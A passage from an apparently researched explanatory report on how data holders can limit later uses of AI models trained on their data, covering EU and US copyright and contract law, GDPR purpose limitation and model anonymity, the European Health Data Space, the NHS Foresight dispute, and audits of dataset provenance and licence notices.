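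Szpunar gave this view in a case brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google over its chatbot Gemini. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) states that training involves acts of reproduction, so copyright is engaged, but that the mining exception generally covers them. He nevertheless advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In addition, the company relied on the special right of press publishers, which covers only online uses, and training is not an online use. Szpunar warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release, adds that his opinion does not bind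 the judges, who were only beginning their deliberations.

Like Company could not show that its work was in the training set, a difficulty any data holder would recognize, so the law on training never became relevant to its case.

The European exception has limits that help the archive. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German report on the opinion, notes that the exception doesn't cover material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. Rights holders can also take their works out of the exception by reserving their rights, so Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, summarises the position as free training unless the publisher opts out. For works on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable. An archive that has reserved its rights can refuse permission to train, so it can also attach conditions to that permission.

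The reservation does not bind research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research, because Article 3 of the same directive gives them a separate exception. Rights holders can't opt out of that exception, and Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict it unenforceable. A university with lawful access to the archive's photographs could therefore train a research model on them whatever the archive's terms said about mining. Article 7 does not protect the general exception in Article 4 in this way, so a contract can bar a company from mining.

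Copyright gives a holder more control when a system fetches the work at the time of use. Gemini can look up current web pages and write its answer from them. Szpunar thought this would infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer reused an article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the article. According to Rijo, he also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to such reuse by putting articles on the open web. If the archive's customer built a service that displayed the archive's photographs beside each result, the archive would have the right to refuse each new display, whereas it has no such opportunity with a detector that has already learned from the photographs.

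American law has no specific exception for text and data mining. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. Verfassungsblog noted in July 2025 that two lower courts had accepted the defence for AI training. One of those judges, Chhabria, said that such copying would often be illegal and that the writers in his case had argued it badly.

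*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* had the opposite outcome. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of the points decided in each judgment. ROSS asked for a licence to the material to build a rival search tool, but Thomson Reuters refused to help a competitor. ROSS then obtained training questions and answers from a contractor, LegalEase, which had written them using Westlaw's summaries. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled that this was not fair use.

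The ruling shows that a data holder in the United States can sometimes refuse to allow training and have a court back the refusal, which gives some weight to the conditions it attaches to its consent. The appeals court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so developers of chatbots and image generators can still argue that their training is fair use. The archive's customer could not rely on that distinction, because its model finds objects and generates nothing, which makes it more like ROSS's search engine than ChatGPT.

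It is less clear whether the resemblance would win the case. ROSS used Westlaw's material to compete with Westlaw, while a model that finds vehicles does not replace an archive of photographs. The archive would have a stronger case if it could show that it sells labelled photographs for training, because the trial judge in ROSS also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. It would also have to show that it owns something copyrightable. Automatic aerial photography may leave little room for the creative choices that copyright protects, and a building's outline and name are close to plain facts.

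Even where training needs permission, enforcing the military ban through a copyright claim takes careful drafting. American courts treat breaking a promise in a licence as a breach of contract, but a licensee that breaks a condition of the licence may be copying without permission. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a breach counts as infringement only if it relates to a right that copyright grants, such as copying or distribution. Players who used the software broke the game's rules but did not infringe Blizzard's copyright.

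Using a trained model to fly a drone does not copy the photographs it was trained on, so the archive could try to tie its ban to the act of training, with words such as "the developer may copy these photographs only to train models that it will not supply to any armed force". If the developer trained the model for civilian customers and sold it to an army two years later, the archive would have to persuade a judge that the copying was lawful at the time but became unlawful afterwards. The archive would have a stronger case if the developer had been negotiating with the army all along.

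Copyright is also territorial, which limits the claim further. Getty, for example, had trouble proving where Stability had trained its model. A developer with a choice of data centres can train in a country whose law allows it, and a court elsewhere may have only the finished model to consider.

### What a contract reaches

A contract binds only its parties, a rule lawyers call privity. If a developer promises an archive that a model trained on its data will have no military use, the developer breaks that promise by selling the model to a defence contractor. The contractor does not breach the agreement by buying the model, because it made no promise to the archive.

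The archive could get round privity by, for example, insisting on a flow-down clause that requires each later agreement to include the ban and name the archive as someone who may enforce it. English law has allowed outsiders to enforce contract terms in this way since 1999, and American courts recognise a similar right for people whom the parties intended to benefit. The archive would then have a direct claim against any customer who signed such an agreement and broke the ban. But a contract cannot impose duties on outsiders, so a later user who signed no agreement would have no contractual duty to the archive.

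Someone who knowingly persuades another person to break a contract can be sued for that as a separate wrong, even if they are not a party to the contract. Thomson Reuters brought such a claim against ROSS alongside its copyright claim, because LegalEase had agreed to Westlaw's terms and ROSS had not. The archive could bring this claim against a contractor that knew of the ban and talked the developer into a sale, but the claim would be very unlikely to succeed against a contractor that downloaded a published file.

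Confidentiality law may reach a little further. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, it is unlawful to use secret information in breach of a contractual limit, and a company that knows of the unlawful use is barred from selling goods that significantly benefit from it. If weights count as goods, this rule could cover a model even if it contains no copies. However, the archive would need to have kept its labelled photographs secret, and an archive that shows its pictures to the public has mostly given up that secrecy. It would also have to show that the secret itself was used unlawfully, even though it had agreed to the training.

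In the United States, a contract can be unenforceable even against someone who accepted it. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Appeals courts disagree about how far this displacement, called preemption, extends. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a non-commercial licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings that copyright did not protect. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. In 2022, the Second Circuit ruled against the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in breach of terms that forbade commercial copying. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, and the court held that its contract claim was in substance a claim about copying, which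 only the copyright owner could bring.

Under the reasoning in *ProCD*, a contract survives copyright preemption because it binds only its parties. This is a problem for anyone who wants a ban to follow a model everywhere, because the closer a licence comes to binding everyone who encounters the work, the more it resembles a private version of copyright.

A ban on military use is probably safer from preemption than a ban on copying. Copyright gives an owner no general right to decide what people do with a work once they lawfully have it, so a promise about use is not obviously equivalent to any right in the statute. European law is also more permissive of contractual restrictions. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the owner of a database with no protection under the EU's database rules may still restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

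Developers face similar problems with their own terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that the restrictions AI companies place on their models are largely untested and may well be unenforceable. They found that companies had suspended some accounts, but that none had sought money or a court order to enforce such terms. Developers had good opportunities to sue. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, forbids uses that would cover fake intimate images of real people, but many people made them anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than any model's developer, later sued website owners.

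Henderson and Lemley suspect that the companies' legal position is weak. Weights may be purely functional, like a procedure, and so not copyrightable. An open-weights licence relies on copyright to bind people who never negotiated with the company, and without it the flow-down clause would be much weaker. A contract might survive, but it would bind only those who dealt with the company, and preemption could defeat some of its terms. This is a problem for the archive even though its own rights are in photographs. A developer that sincerely wanted to pass on the ban on military use, and published its model under a licence like Open RAIL-M, might have no right in the weights with which to enforce the ban.

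Henderson and Lemley don't entirely regret this. Private terms can discourage honest safety research and protect incumbents from competition, and they let companies control things they don't own. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and forbid them by statute. A statute is made through a public process and binds a company whether or not it signed anything. Legislation can also strengthen a contract. California's AI Transparency Act, which they discuss, requires covered developers to oblige their licensees to keep a system's ability to label its output as AI-made. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

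Legislation is a poor substitute for consent when the data holder objects to a use the legislature approves of. Few parliaments will forbid their own armed forces to use computer vision. The archive's ban on that use is useful to it because the use is legal, and a legislature setting the limits instead would probably set this one differently.

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that their argument concerns standard terms that companies offer to anyone, often over things they may not own. A data holder with files that nobody else has can negotiate with a developer it knows, hand over the files only after both have signed, and sue on the agreement if the developer breaks it, without a court having to decide whether weights are copies. Fair use does not help the developer, because it is a defence to copyright infringement and a company can agree not to do something that copyright would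 allow.

Two American lawsuits involve roughly this kind of bargain. In *Fastcase v. Alexi*, filed in federal court in Washington on 26 November 2025, a legal research company sued a developer of AI tools for lawyers to which it had licensed a database of court decisions. Fastcase alleges in its complaint that the licence allowed only internal research and that Alexi used the data to build a competing commercial product. Court decisions are in the public domain in the United States, so the claim rests heavily on the contract. It also depends on whether "internal research" includes training a model on a company's own premises and then selling the model's answers. The Montreal Data License had separated research, internal use and the sale of outputs in 2019 to avoid this ambiguity.

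*Lehrman v. Lovo* involves informal promises about how voice recordings would be used. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr to buyers who turned out to be working for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. Lehrman says he was told his recordings were only for academic research, and Sage says she was told hers were for test scripts for radio advertisements. Both later found Lovo selling what they say are clones of their voices. On 10 July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their copyright claims but allowed their claims for breach of contract and under New York laws on deceptive business practices and the commercial use of a person's voice. A judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling did not decide whether Lovo was liable.

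Lovo is encouraging for data holders because an assurance about purpose, given in marketplace messages, was enough for a contract claim to survive even after training had transformed the recordings. In both cases, though, the plaintiff is trying to enforce the terms against the company that made the deal, not against a third party.

Getty itself has turned to negotiation with at least one developer. Gould (2026) reports in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that Getty announced a licensing agreement with OpenAI in June 2026 for the display of its images. A small archive can't expect OpenAI to negotiate with it, but a company that needs aerial photographs with every vehicle outlined may do so.

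### The archive's claims over the drones

The argument that the model is a copy would barely help the archive. The vision model takes in a photograph and returns outlines and labels. It can't be prompted to reproduce the archive's pictures, so the evidence that persuaded the Munich court would not exist, and under the High Court's reasoning in Getty the claim would fail for the same reason. If the developer had trained an image generator on the photographs, and had repeated some of them many times, the archive might find a few memorised pictures in the model and could then object to anyone copying it, including the army. Its success would depend on which pictures the model had memorised, which is unrelated to how much the photographs had contributed to the model's skill at finding vehicles.

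Requiring permission to train helps the archive mainly against developers that have no licence. An archive is in a fair position in the EU if it keeps its full-resolution files off the web, reserves its rights where it does publish, and can show that it sells training data. After ROSS, such an archive is also in a better position than before in part of the United States. It can make a developer ask for a licence. But the copyright claim is against whoever did the training, in the country where they did it. The contractor would also copy photographs when it fine-tuned the model, but those would be its own pictures of armoured vehicles, not the archive's.

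The contract is the archive's best means of control, and the archive should use it to restrict things it can observe. It will probably never see a drone's software, so a bare ban on military use is hard to police, but anyone can see whether the developer has published the model's weights. The archive could therefore forbid publication, limit sales to customers it has approved, require each customer to accept the ban in a form the archive can enforce, and reserve the right to inspect the developer's customer records. If the developer published the model anyway, the archive could prove the breach with a web address, without examining the weights or finding out what the army was doing.

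An archive that proves a breach of contract may still recover little, because courts usually award the money a claimant has lost, and an archive that objects to war may have lost none. The contract can fix a sum in advance. English courts will enforce that sum if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it, and American courts ask whether it was a reasonable estimate of the loss. A large enough sum might make a developer refuse to sell to a military contractor. The archive could also ask a court to block a sale before it happens, or insist on a term that requires the developer to delete the model after a breach.

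None of these terms binds the army once it has a copy from the volunteers' web page. The archive has no contract with the army and, for this kind of model, no convincing copyright claim. Even with a convincing claim, the archive might win only money, because US law, for example, does not let a copyright owner get an injunction against the federal government.

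## Consent and purpose limits in data protection law

Data protection law binds any organisation that handles information about identifiable people, regardless of who owns the data or signed a contract. If it applied to trained models, it could bind buyers and downloaders that a contract would not cover. It does little for the archive, whose photographs show roofs and cars and hardly anyone recognisable. It matters much more to a hospital. Suppose patients agree to research on heart disease, and a developer uses their records to train a model that predicts heart attacks. An insurer later buys a copy and uses it to set premiums, a purpose the patients never agreed to.

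### Purpose and consent in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places most duties on "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5, a controller must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists what a controller should weigh when judging whether a new purpose is compatible: its link with the old one, the setting in which people gave their data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them, and safeguards such as encryption. Giving patients' medical records to an insurer to set premiums would almost certainly fail this test.

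Article 5 loosens this rule for scientific research, treating further processing as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. A hospital can therefore often let researchers use records it collected to treat patients, but it still needs a legal basis, and health data needs a further justification under Article 9.

Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it. After withdrawal, the controller must stop the processing that relied on consent and erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. If a patient withdraws consent a year after a developer finished training a model on their data, the training remains lawful, and the patient's remaining claim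 depends on whether the model still contains personal data.

Many developers rely on "legitimate interests" rather than consent. This legal basis requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people whose data they use. Those people can object, but they cannot withdraw consent because they never gave it.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so neither rule applies to a model whose weights are anonymous. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked for guidance on this from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities. The EDPB replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

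Models designed to provide information about people in their training data can never be anonymous. The example in the EDPB's opinion is a generator fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic that person's voice. For all other models, the authorities have to decide case by case whether the model is anonymous. The EDPB warns that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it, and that storing information as mathematical relationships does not make it anonymous if someone can extract it.

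The test has two parts. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model, including by statistical inference. It must also be very unlikely that queries would return such data, whether or not the user was looking for it. Both parts take account of every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A model that returns a risk score from twenty measurements has a fair chance of passing, and a better chance than a model that can generate whole medical histories.

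The EDPB says that a developer claiming its model is anonymous must supply evidence, such as records of how it limited the personal data it collected and how well the model resisted attacks. This is an advantage over a contract or copyright claim, in which the data holder usually has to prove what went into the model. Under the GDPR, a public authority can demand the developer's documents, and the developer must be able to show that it complied.

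### What unlawful training does to later use

The opinion also covers what happens if a developer, such as the hospital's, trained a model on personal data without a valid legal basis.

If the heart model still contains personal data and the developer runs it, an order to delete that data would also prevent the developer from using the data in the model. Without such an order, the authority has to decide whether training and deployment served separate purposes and how far the unlawful training affects the later use. A developer that relies on legitimate interests for deployment must count the unlawful training against itself when it weighs those interests.

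If the insurer runs a copy of the model that still contains personal data, it is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing. The EDPB expects authorities to ask whether the insurer appropriately checked that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether an authority or court had already found an infringement. It should be more thorough when the use is riskier for the patients. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to declare compliance with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive.

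If the developer made the model anonymous before anyone deployed it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, and that the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. Authorities can still act against the original training, for example by imposing a fine. They can also order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model if erasing part of the dataset is impossible and the order is proportionate. The opinion therefore seems to allow an order against the developer even if its model is anonymous, but it gives no comparable ground for stopping an insurer that already has a copy from using it.

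The hospital's patients are in a weaker position than any of these examples suggests, because the developer trained the model lawfully and the patients object only to what the insurer did afterwards. The opinion expressly leaves out any analysis of whether purposes are compatible, stating only that authorities should assess whether the rule applies. If the model is anonymous, the insurer can use it for premiums, hiring or anything else without breaching the GDPR in relation to the patients. The insurer's own customers have rights because it feeds their data into the model, but the patients can't use those rights to enforce the limits of their own consent.

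If the model is not anonymous, the insurer needs its own legal basis for processing the patients' data and has to justify using it for a purpose far from the one they agreed to. The patients therefore have more control over a model that reveals their personal data than over an anonymous one. A developer that removes every trace of individual patients from the model serves the aim of privacy law, and is then free to sell the model to the insurer.

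### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February. The two institutions must then negotiate, so the GDPR's current wording still applies.

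The Council's text would add an Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI with personal data. Max Schrems, founder of the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls this "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in the group's statement *AI* and argues that AI companies' profits would typically prevail over people's right to privacy. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and people could still object. KIberblick's reading seems closer to current law, since that balancing is part of the legal basis. But both readings leave less room for consent, and so for any conditions attached to it.

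Another change concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. However, KIberblick notes that a new Article 25a restores part of the Commission's proposal. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it, unless the recipient was processing it on someone else's behalf. A hospital could then send coded records to an independent developer that could not identify the patients, and purpose limitation would not apply to the developer's use of those records, even before any question arose about the weights of a model trained on them.

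The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, also addresses sensitive data that ends up in a model by accident. A recital says that if removing such data would mean re-engineering the model, the controller should protect the data from being "processed for other purposes". That comes close to a purpose limit on the contents of a model. The recital would not have helped the hospital's patients, because it covers only sensitive data that the developer tried to avoid, and this developer wanted their records. According to KIberblick's summary, the October text requires a company that can't delete such data to keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

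The definition of research may matter more, because if training a commercial model counted as research, a company could argue that the training was automatically compatible with whatever purpose the data had originally served. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, explains that the Commission wants to define research in the GDPR for the first time. Its definition includes technological development and allows for a commercial interest. Some members of the European Parliament want to state that building and testing AI can count as research, while others want to exclude it. Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading the work, would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest.

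### Purpose limits for the model itself

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models*, propose to close the gap by regulating the trained model instead of its training data. They argue that much of the power of data companies comes from possessing trained models, which often consist of anonymous data even when the training data was personal. In their view, data protection law and the AI Act do little to prevent misuse because both concentrate on procedures for handling data. To prevent harm, they want the law to control where and how people may use and reuse a model. Under such a rule, the heart model could be restricted to medical use, and the insurer would break the law by setting premiums with it even if the model contained no patient's data.

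A purpose limit is easy to picture for a model that predicts heart attacks, but much harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. Hanley and colleagues note that developers of brain models already use decades-old clinical research data to build models with open-ended uses. *Digital Omnibus*, a legal commentary on the Commission's proposal, argues that the GDPR's requirement to fix purposes in advance fits AI only to a limited extent, because it is often hard to predict what an AI system will derive from data. A developer could declare a purpose as broad as "assisting users", which would rule out almost nothing, but if the law required a narrow one, most ordinary uses of a chatbot would be illegal.

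A lawmaker could avoid much of this difficulty by listing forbidden purposes instead of permitted ones. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, but the law can still forbid using it to set insurance premiums. Someone would have to detect the forbidden use, which is difficult when the weights are public. The legislature would also decide which purposes to forbid. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want democratic control over models, which is a different aim from giving each patient or hospital a veto.

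### Forbidden purposes for health data

The EU's European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, sets up a system for reusing health records (secondary use) and lists purposes for which they may not be reused. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029. A researcher or company will apply to a national body for a permit, which can cover training and testing AI for health care.

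Article 54 prohibits several uses whatever the applicant offers in return. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm the people it describes, or to decide on job offers, insurance premiums or loan terms. The article also bans advertising, activities that conflict with ethical provisions in national law, and the development of products or services that may harm individuals or society. Its examples of such products include weaponry, tobacco and illicit drugs. Few statutes come closer to the condition the archive wanted. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

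The prohibition applies to seeking access to the data and processing it. Permit holders will work inside a secure environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. If a heart model met that standard, its developer could remove it, and the model would also fall outside the GDPR because it contained no personal data. An insurer that later bought the model would have neither handled the records nor held a permit. The authorities could pursue a developer that had planned the sale from the start, but they would have a weaker case if the insurer approached the developer two years later.

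Patients can opt out of secondary use without giving a reason, but opting out does not affect permits that the authorities have already issued. The opt-out applies to secondary use in general, and the regulation does not require countries to let a patient accept cancer research but refuse commercial AI.

### Foresight and the Covid-19 records

England has had a dispute over a purpose limit on data used to train a model. During the pandemic, family doctors' practices supplied patient data for research on Covid-19. Researchers at University College London and King's College London later trained a model called Foresight on the NHS records of about 57 million people, including that data. According to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history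 much as ChatGPT predicts the next word.

The slides in *UK AI 2025* (2025) state that the data was available only for research related to Covid-19. They also list a plan to test how well the Foresight model predicts the risk of about 1,500 diseases, under the heading of the direct and indirect effects of Covid-19. A pandemic affects most of medicine indirectly, so this may have been a legitimate Covid project. But a model that can predict 1,500 diseases is useful for far more than Covid research, and the British Heart Foundation reported that the researchers were exploring how to expand its scope responsibly.

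On 29 May 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England, which runs the health service, asking it to pause a project that put patients' Covid data into an AI model. The committee also recommended that NHS England refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, the committee had not known that the data was being used this way. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said doctors wanted to be sure nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). In July the privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO, arguing that a single line in a 2020 register of data uses did not describe a project that began in 2023.

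The anonymity argument can arise as early as the training stage. Defending NHS England, a spokesperson quoted by the news site DESIblitz said that the training data was anonymised and that the GDPR "would therefore not apply". Legal experts replied that removing identifying details is not the same as making data anonymous. Since leaving the EU, the UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, with the same principle of purpose limitation. If NHS England was right, that principle did not apply even to the training, and the doctors would have had to rely on medical confidentiality and the terms on which they had released the records.

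NHS England paused the project, and a July 2026 copy of its *Foresight AI case study* still describes it as paused more than a year later. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on whether the training was lawful. The ICO's log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records only that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England from someone who requested it.

The doctors got the project halted without a ruling because the model had never left NHS England's secure environment. If the researchers had published the weights, the same letter might have stopped further training but not the use of copies.

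### Defence and national security

The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its recitals give national security as an example. It also excludes what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which includes defence. Member states can also restrict people's rights under the GDPR by statute to protect national security or defence. These exclusions don't automatically cover a private company with a military customer. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when a state made telecoms companies hand data to its security agencies, although the agencies' own activities were a matter for the state. A contractor that trains a targeting model on personal data may therefore still have to comply with the GDPR, even if the army that runs the model does not.

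The AI Act has a broader exclusion. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The recitals add that a system sold for civilian use falls outside the Act when it is used for those purposes, with or without modification. If a developer sold the archive's vision model for counting traffic and an army installed a copy in its drones, the Act would no longer cover that copy.

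## Records of which data went into which model

Most ways of enforcing a use restriction depend on knowing what data a developer used. In its case against Google, Like Company had trouble partly because nothing showed that its articles were in Gemini's training set. The insurer that buys a heart model is supposed to check where the training data came from. Both need a provenance record, which documents where data came from, on what terms, and which models developers trained on it. Such a record binds nobody by itself, but without one, a contractor may not know about a ban on military use.

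For the archive's condition to be visible to the army, the record needs five kinds of entry.

| Entry | For the archive's photographs | Where it usually goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 50,000 labelled aerial photographs, with an identifier for each file | A compiler merges collections or publishes only links |
| Terms | No military use, and the date on which the archive set this condition | Someone uploads the data, or a model, under a different licence label |
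| Transformations | Cropped, resized and mixed with 4.95 million other pictures | A developer cleans and filters the data without describing how |
| Models trained on the data | The developer's vision model | The developer releases the model without naming its datasets |
| Descendants | The volunteers' smaller copy and the contractor's fine-tuned version | A redistributor doesn't name the model it started from |

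The archive can write the first two entries itself, but it needs the developer's help with the next two and the help of people it has never dealt with for the last.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a standard list of questions for dataset creators, including whether there are tasks the data should not be used for and whether any repository lists the systems that use it. But someone who downloads a model has no particular reason to look up the datasheets of its training data. Documentation is also patchy, even where reviewers ask for it. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that the origins of datasets published through NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were often unclear because their creators described their filtering ambiguously.

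### Losing the source and the terms

A collection scraped from the web can lose the record of its sources when it is first assembled. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators published the captions and the addresses from which the image files can be downloaded, but not the addresses of the web pages where the images appeared. That matters because many websites keep their images on another company's servers. Among images from the fifty most common domains, about 46% came from content delivery networks and hosting services, whose terms reveal little about what the website or photographer allows.

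Owners had stated their wishes in several places that barely overlapped. Lee and colleagues searched the captions, metadata and text within the images of 47.7 million images with English captions, and found signs of a copyright claim in about 2.6% of them, which suggests roughly 122 million such images in the whole collection. They estimated from a hand-checked sample that 9% to 13% of images had watermarks, which automatic detectors were bad at finding. About 60% of the images from the top fifty domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

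Some owners seem to have changed their minds after the collection was made. Common Crawl, the source of CommonPool's image addresses, obeys robots.txt, yet many of the sites now block its crawler. Their addresses are still in the list that downloaders use. These figures concern objections to collection, and only 3.2% of the images from the top fifty domains came from sites whose terms rule out AI use as well as scraping. A downloader would be even less likely to notice an archive's narrower condition, such as no military use.

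Finished datasets tend to have a licence label, but it is often wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets to their origins, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and reported omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% in the licence information on popular hosting sites. Its later audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but over 80% of the content in widely used ones came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. The initiative calls it "license laundering" when someone relabels a dataset more permissively than its creators intended, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026).

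### Three datasets of faces and people

Restrictions have also failed to follow data into models when the source was famous and the licence was clear about the data itself. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied 946 papers that cited three image collections or works derived from them. Microsoft released the first, MS-Celeb-1M, for non-commercial research. It held about 10 million pictures of supposed celebrities. The second, DukeMTMC, was footage from Duke University's campus for testing systems that track people across cameras. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was a set of news photographs for testing face recognition.

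Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on GitHub, a website for sharing software, that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Three kept the non-commercial condition, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. The same thing happened with ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures restricted to non-commercial research and education. Popular programming tools such as PyTorch came with models already trained on it. A PyTorch representative, relaying the legal team's guidance, wrote that such models "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use". A company could therefore avoid a fairly clear breach of ImageNet's terms by downloading a model that someone else had trained instead of training its own. Peng and colleagues report what they call anecdotal evidence from online discussions that companies did this.

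Microsoft and the creators of DukeMTMC withdrew their image collections in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had gathered the images and who was using them. Companies tied to mass surveillance had used both collections in research papers. The withdrawals removed the official copies of the licences as well as the images, but other copies of the images stayed in circulation. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, Peng and colleagues counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC in 2020, 72 of them through derived datasets. Someone who obtained the data that way could no longer read the original terms on the university's website.

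Better record-keeping would have made the misuse of datasets easier to measure. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues checked for a stable identifier had one, and in 42 of 446 cases they couldn't tell which dataset a paper meant. They regard their counts as lower bounds. Better records would not have fixed the licence terms, however. DukeMTMC's licence forbade commercial purposes, and a police force or an army is not a commercial user.

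### How many notices reach an application

Jewitt and colleagues traced licence notices from datasets to models to the software that uses those models. They started with the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", plus the models those were derived from. They then looked up the training datasets that developers had declared. To find software that used the models, they searched GitHub and examined the code to exclude programs that only mentioned a model. This produced 124,278 chains linking 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

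The audit covered three permissive licences: MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause. Anyone who redistributes work under them must keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Among items labelled with one of these licences, 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models included both, compared with 74.2% of applications. Jewitt and colleagues think the designs of GitHub and Hugging Face may explain the difference. GitHub users customarily add a licence file, while Hugging Face users choose a label that appears on the model's page.

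They then traced what happened to the few complete notices. Of 58 links between a fully documented dataset and a model, 16 preserved the dataset's notice, or 27.59%. Of 2,104 links between a fully documented model and an application, 121 preserved the model's notice, or 5.75%. If the two steps were independent, the chance of a notice surviving both would be

$$0.2759 \times 0.0575 \approx 0.016$$

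or about 1.6%. This is only an illustration. The second rate describes the model's own notice, and nobody measured how often a dataset's notice survives that step. With only 58 links, sampling error alone would allow a true first rate of anywhere from about 18% to 40%. The steps are probably not independent either, since a developer who looks after one notice is likely to look after another. Among 27 applications that had both a fully documented dataset and a fully documented model behind them, 12 preserved both notices.

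None of these licences restricts use, so the audit doesn't directly show what would happen to a military ban. A ban might get more attention than an attribution line, but it also gives people a reason to drop it. The audit does show that developers often lose text that would be no burden to keep. It also covers only the best-documented part of the field, because only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare any training dataset. A larger share, 29.6%, name the model they derive from, so the contractor would have a better chance of tracing its copy to the developer than to the archive.

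### Records that an outsider can check

A developer that wants to hide its use of the archive's photographs can leave them out of its records. Cryptography makes some of these omissions harder.

The simplest tool is a signed manifest, in which the developer lists the hash of every training file beside its source and terms, then signs the list with a digital key. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated code. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing the parts of a piece of software, already have extensions for AI models. Signing takes almost no computation compared with training, and it proves who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. The archive could search the list for its files only if the developer had hashed the originals, since even resizing a photograph changes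 its hash.

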